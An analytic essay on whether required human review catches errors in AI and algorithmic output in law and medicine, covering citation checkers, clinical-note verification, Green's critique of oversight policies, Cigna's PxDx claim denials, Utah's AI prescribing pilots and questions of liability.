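Such software can miss false citations or flag real ones. False alarms are hard to avoid because many trial court decisions are missing from databases. Suppose a program catches 95% of nonexistent cases and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. In a brief with 40 citations, two of them invented, it would flag about 1.9 invented cases and 0.8 real ones on average, so most of its warnings would be right. If lawyers became more careful and only one brief in ten contained an invented case, about eight warnings in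 nine would be false alarms. Lawyers might then ignore the warnings, even though looking up a flagged case takes about a minute.

These rates are invented for the example. A law firm needs measured rates for the product it uses, with separate figures for nonexistent cases, false quotations and unsupported arguments. A single accuracy figure could hide poor results on the harder checks. The software should also flag problems without changing the document. In *Gamez*, the lawyer blamed an AI citation tool for adding hallucinations to a later draft.

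Some judges also want lawyers to check their opponents' citations, a demand that the law professor Eugene Volokh discussed in June 2026. Opponents are in some ways ideal reviewers because they have to read the brief anyway, know the area of law, and gain if an authority turns out to be false. A duty to report errors would stop them from staying silent for tactical reasons, as the opposing lawyers in the IBSpot.com case may have done.

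When the opposing lawyer checks the citations, a client who did nothing wrong has to pay for the work. If each of 40 citations takes one minute to look up, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour would bill $200 to confirm that the cases exist, and much more to read them. A court could reduce the unfairness by making the filer pay when the opponent finds an invented case. The filer's lawyer might also check less carefully if he expects the other side to do it, and if the opponent has no lawyer, there may be no useful second check.

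### Comparing a clinical note with the record

VeriFact is a research system for checking AI-written clinical text. It splits the text into single statements, searches the patient's record for relevant passages, and uses a language model to assess whether those passages support each statement. A doctor could then start with the unsupported statements instead of rereading the whole record, which could save a lot of work on chart summaries.

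The record has to contain the relevant information, though. A new symptom the patient mentioned this morning may not be in any earlier note, so the software could flag a true statement. The transcript or recording of the consultation is a better source for checking an ambient scribe's draft. If an earlier note wrongly says the patient has diabetes, the software may also find support for a summary that repeats the mistake.

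Checking each sentence of a note also can't reveal what the note leaves out. To find omissions, the software would have to start from the record and look for what is missing from the note, and the model that Fox and colleagues tested this way still missed most omissions. A doctor who sees that every sentence has support might wrongly conclude that the note is complete.

VeriFact's developers compared the software's judgements with clinicians' judgements. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show whether doctors who use the software sign fewer faulty notes. A trial could give doctors the same drafts, with and without the software's flags, and count the errors left in the signed notes. It should count omissions separately, because doctors might catch more false statements with the software but fewer missing facts.

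### Testing and supporting the reviewers

None of these tools measures how many errors a hospital's own doctors catch. A hospital could measure this by having the software add a false statement to a small share of drafts, record whether the doctor removes it, and reveal it before the note enters the patient's record. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

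Planting errors in AI output might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often. Researchers have planted errors in experiments to measure detection, but no trial seems to show that doing so routinely helps clinicians catch more real AI errors. A doctor might learn to spot the planted mistakes without getting better at noticing omissions. The hospital would also need a reliable way to remove any planted errors the doctor missed, because one left in place could harm a patient.

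Measuring each doctor's detection rate reliably would take time. If a doctor signs 100 notes a week and the software plants an error in one note in 50, she gets about eight tests a month. If she catches 70% of the errors, the margin of error is more than 30 percentage points either way. Ten doctors together would get about 80 tests a month, with a margin of about 10 points. A clinic could therefore track its overall detection rate fairly quickly, but it shouldn't judge one doctor on a month's results.

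In an audit, a reviewer looks for real errors by checking a random sample of signed notes or finished briefs against the recordings or judgments, without relying on the signer's review. This finds errors that don't show up in the editing logs of AI scribes. But even if an audit of 60 notes finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be almost 5%.

A law firm could use random audits to give lawyers a stronger reason to check their citations. If it audited 5% of briefs before filing, a lawyer who never checked his citations would have a 64% chance of being audited at least once in his next 20 briefs. The firm could also correct any errors the audits found before filing the briefs.

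Limits on review volume are meant to prevent the rushed approvals that AB 1979 allows. US federal rules already limit each person who examines cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, and they require the laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the cases judged negative. A similar limit for AI output would have to allow for the difference between a routine prescription renewal and a summary of a complicated hospital stay.

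Protected time gives reviewers a fixed period for checking without other work. The evidence that it helps reviewers catch errors is indirect. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more on AI output when they had less time to decide. More time might therefore help, but a doctor could spend it on other work, such as answering messages.

Extra checking could also use up the time AI saves. Suppose a doctor used to spend two hours a day on notes and an ambient scribe cuts that by 30%, as in the cardiology clinic's first evaluation. She saves 36 minutes, but two more minutes of checking on each of 20 notes would take 40. A hospital could test whether the extra checking is worthwhile by requiring it in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how many planted errors its doctors catch in those weeks and in the others.

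## When does a required human check add nothing, and who answers for the error?

Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a required check can miss most errors and still change who gets blamed for them. He surveyed 41 policies that assign a person to oversee government algorithms, such as the tools courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. His argument has five steps.

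1. These policies protect the public only if the overseers can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. The evidence suggests that people usually can't. They follow bad advice and override good advice.
3. The policies therefore leave most of the mistakes in place.
4. Because a person appears to be in control, agencies can adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.
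5. When someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

People can catch some AI errors in law and medicine. Anyone with a legal database, for example, can find out that a case doesn't exist. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is much closer to the truth for omissions and wrong diagnoses. When doctors in Biro's study reviewed drafts of ordinary messages to patients, they missed two-thirds of the faulty ones.

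The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows what an agency would have done without the policy. Ontario comes close to an example. Officials there approved error-prone AI scribes and defended them by saying that doctors must review the notes, although nobody had measured how many errors the doctors would catch.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

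### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the person closest to a failure, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but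 had kept the reactor running. Early headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management and design, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. In another case she mentions, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors never charged the company.

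The lawyers in *Mata* don't fit Elish's description well. They could have looked up the cases in minutes, they had every right to leave them out, and nobody had hidden anything from them. A doctor has less chance of catching an omission in a scribe's draft if her clinic books patients every ten minutes and has already deleted the recording. Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to catch the error.

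### Reasons to keep a person involved anyway

Human review has purposes besides catching errors. A patient or litigant may want someone who can give reasons for a decision and lose a licence over a bad one. They may have facts to add that are missing from the file. A patient may have agreed to be treated by a doctor, not a program. These reasons for review don't depend on a high detection rate, so Green's evidence doesn't defeat them.

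A required human check can give a patient an explanation and a hearing only if the reviewer knows something about the case. A doctor who signs a refusal without reading the file can't explain it and hasn't heard the patient. An appeal to someone who does read the file may serve the patient better than a signature on the original decision, provided patients use it.

Defenders of oversight can also reply that weak review can be improved. The experiments with confidence ratings and forcing designs support this up to a point, but better review takes time. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and "are on a tight schedule" (summarised in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

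His argument is persuasive against rules that assume review works, but much less so against a hospital that measures how often its reviewers catch errors and acts on the result. It is also incomplete without a comparison to what the algorithm replaces. Doctors' own notes contain many discrepancies, so rejecting a flawed AI scribe doesn't by itself give patients accurate records.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

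The best-known example of a review that may have been in name only comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. When a claim's codes didn't match the list, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

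According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

The system appealed to Cigna in large part because review was expensive. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims than to contest them. Requiring a doctor to review denials therefore protected patients partly through its cost, and that protection disappeared once a doctor could sign thousands of denials in an afternoon. Cigna estimated in 2014 that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

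Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the denials. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. We can't infer from one reversal how many of the other denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few denials reach an outside reviewer. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit put the appeal rate at roughly 0.2%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

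Cigna disputes the account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that the review takes place after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim, and that neither AI nor an algorithm powers the process. If the reported description is right, PxDx is a fairly simple matching program, so the case is evidence about nominal review, not about the errors of language models.

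Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that PxDx denied claims "without any real doctor involvement", although Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it could interpret its policies to allow PxDx because its doctors controlled the process. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. He held that a policy requiring a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

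This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, not a partial summary judgment, as Hilton describes it. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Drozd therefore didn't find that the doctors had merely pushed a button. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed all the plaintiffs' direct claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again.

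| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Doctors spent 1.2 seconds per denial on average | Reported from internal documents; no court finding |
| Doctors signed denials without opening files | Former employees and plaintiffs say so; Cigna calls this incorrect |
| PxDx is an algorithm | Alleged; Cigna denied it in its formal answer |
| PxDx denied the claims of three early plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung | A Cigna medical officer swore that it did not; the plaintiffs had no contrary evidence |
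| A doctor's click counts as a medical director's decision under the policies | Drozd rejected this reading |
| Cigna broke the law | Undecided |

The case was still in the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

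Drozd's ruling suggests how a judge might approach a clinic that approves prescriptions in batches. If a law or contract requires a doctor to decide, a court may examine what the doctor did beyond clicking to approve. But Drozd was interpreting insurance policies, so his ruling doesn't settle the meaning of state laws that let only clinicians issue denials.

### When the reviewer makes a better system worse

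A reviewer can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so more thorough review isn't always better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

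Those experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all of them tested systems much weaker than today's. The 2024 diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues had a similar result, with GPT-4 alone outscoring the doctors who used it.

More recent comparisons have mostly repeated the pattern for written cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (Nature, 2025), McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 20 clinicians difficult cases from a medical journal. The model alone included the correct diagnosis in its top ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases, compared with 51.7% for clinicians using the model and 44.4% for clinicians using ordinary search tools. In the earlier Pakistani trial and the one by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone also did at least as well as the doctors who used it.

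These results don't show that hospitals should let AI diagnose patients unsupervised. Someone had already examined each patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, and for most of these cases the correct answer was known. A doctor in a clinic has to collect the facts, and can notice that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. In the experiments with planted errors, a doctor's review could help, but only if the doctor was willing to reject the AI's advice.

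A short calculation shows how both effects add up. Let *p* again be the share of AI outputs that are wrong and *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects. Let *o* be the share of correct outputs that she changes into wrong ones. After review, the share of wrong answers is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A doctor corrects 40 of them, which leaves 60, but she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct answers, which adds 45 new errors. The total is now 105, five more than without her. Counting only the mistakes she caught would make her review look valuable because it would leave out the errors she added.

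Review reduces the number of errors only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*o*. If *p* is 10% and *d* is 40%, review helps as long as the doctor spoils no more than 4.4% of the correct answers. If a better model gets only 2% wrong and *d* stays the same, that limit falls to 0.8%. So as AI improves, reviewers have to override it more selectively while staying alert to rarer errors.

The count also treats every error as equally bad. If the 40 corrected mistakes were missed heart attacks and the 45 new ones were unnecessary blood tests, the patients would be much better off with the doctor. Hospitals therefore need to know which errors their reviewers add as well as which they correct.

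Whether to require an override thus depends on how good the clinician and the AI each are at a particular task.

| | AI usually right | AI often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician usually right** | Routine review adds little; sampling may be enough | The clinician should decide, and may do better without the AI's answer |
| **Clinician often wrong** | Overrides can do harm, so they should need a specific reason | Neither answer is safe; the patient needs a test, a specialist or more time |

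When a doctor and an AI are both often wrong, their agreement can be especially misleading because it looks like confirmation. But it is hard to classify tasks by how often each is wrong. A model may be excellent at diagnosing common rashes but poor at diagnosing the same rashes on darker skin, and an average accuracy figure would hide that. A patient's case may also change category as soon as she mentions a new symptom.

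AI can also check the clinician's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried this with OpenAI in a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits. The software ran in the background and alerted clinicians when it detected a possible mistake. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. Clinicians still made the decisions, and they started from their own answers instead of the AI's. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the study didn't compare this arrangement with AI alone.

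### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing what happens when a clinician doesn't approve every prescription. The state can suspend parts of its licensing rules for a company that agrees to conditions, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes five pilots under this arrangement. Doctronic has used AI to prescribe for chronic conditions since late 2025. Legion Health signed a one-year agreement in March 2026 that allows a chatbot to authorise refills of psychiatric medication.

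Utah announced three more on 13 October 2026. August AI may refill existing prescriptions for adults in stable health, excluding controlled drugs. Nolla Health may issue first prescriptions and renewals for acne creams, based on AI scoring of photographs of the patient's face. Expect Fitness uses AI to develop pelvic floor physiotherapy plans.

The three new agreements reduce human oversight in phases. Nolla's requires physicians to review every prescription in the first phase, but only a sample of at least 10% by the last. To move from one phase to the next, the AI must reach 95% concordance and miss no "hard stops", presumably warning signs that should prevent it from prescribing at all.

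This comes closer to what Green asks for than most laws on human review, because the company has to produce evidence before it can reduce oversight. But concordance measures whether the AI and the doctor agree, and a doctor who sees the AI's prescription before deciding may simply go along with it. A 95% concordance rate would be far more informative if the doctor prescribed first, without seeing the AI's choice. The remaining 5% of cases also need examining, since the AI may have been right in some of them.

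A 10% sample is useful for monitoring the system but offers little protection to an individual patient. Out of 3,000 prescriptions, physicians would review 300. If they disagreed with 5% of those, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. But if three of the 3,000 contained a dangerous mistake, the sample would have only a 27% chance of including at least one of them. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be much harder to defend for psychiatric drugs, where a patient's condition can change between refills.

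No results seem to be available yet on whether patients in the pilots do as well as they would with a doctor. Holland & Knight mention an independent security review that found vulnerabilities in Doctronic's chatbot that routine checks of its prescriptions might not have revealed. The agreements suspend only specified licensing rules. They leave federal law in force, do not change the standard of care, and do not protect anyone from a malpractice claim.

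### Who is liable

Holland & Knight warns that human review may not provide much legal protection if it is nominal, late or unable to change the outcome. The person who signed is still the easiest to hold responsible. Courts sanction lawyers for false citations whichever tool produced them, and a doctor who follows bad advice can be negligent if a reasonably careful doctor would have rejected it. Holding the signer responsible is sensible for an invented case, which the signer could have caught in a minute, but less so for errors that almost nobody in that position would have caught.

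The firm or hospital often has more control over those errors. It chooses the software, sets the workload and decides whether to keep recordings. Under Rule 11, a law firm must normally share responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers, and in *Mata* the court penalised the firm as well as the two lawyers. A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and can be liable for its own if it buys an unsafe system or leaves no time for review. Many American doctors are independent contractors, though, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable. In the California case, the patients sued Cigna and not the doctors whose names were on the letters. That seems right if the company designed the process and tracked how fast each doctor cleared the claims, as ProPublica reported.

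Vendors can correct an error for every user at once, but they are often the hardest to hold liable. They usually tell customers in their contracts to verify the output, and a required human check strengthens the argument that the customer rather than the software caused the harm. In most US states, makers of drugs and medical devices can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor instead. Courts have had few chances to decide how far that rule applies to AI. Outside medicine, a Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because its user had received warnings that the chatbot could be wrong.

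European law is shifting more of the liability to vendors. A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. A patient harmed because an AI scribe got a drug name wrong might therefore have a claim against its developer. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client who lost a lawsuit over a chatbot's invented case would have no claim under it.

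Even a patient with a good claim has to show where the error came from. If a signed note omits an allergy, the software may have left it out, or the doctor may have deleted it by accident. A clinic can find out which happened if it has kept the recording, the AI's first draft and the edits. If it has kept only the signed note, the record names only the doctor, even when the software made the error.
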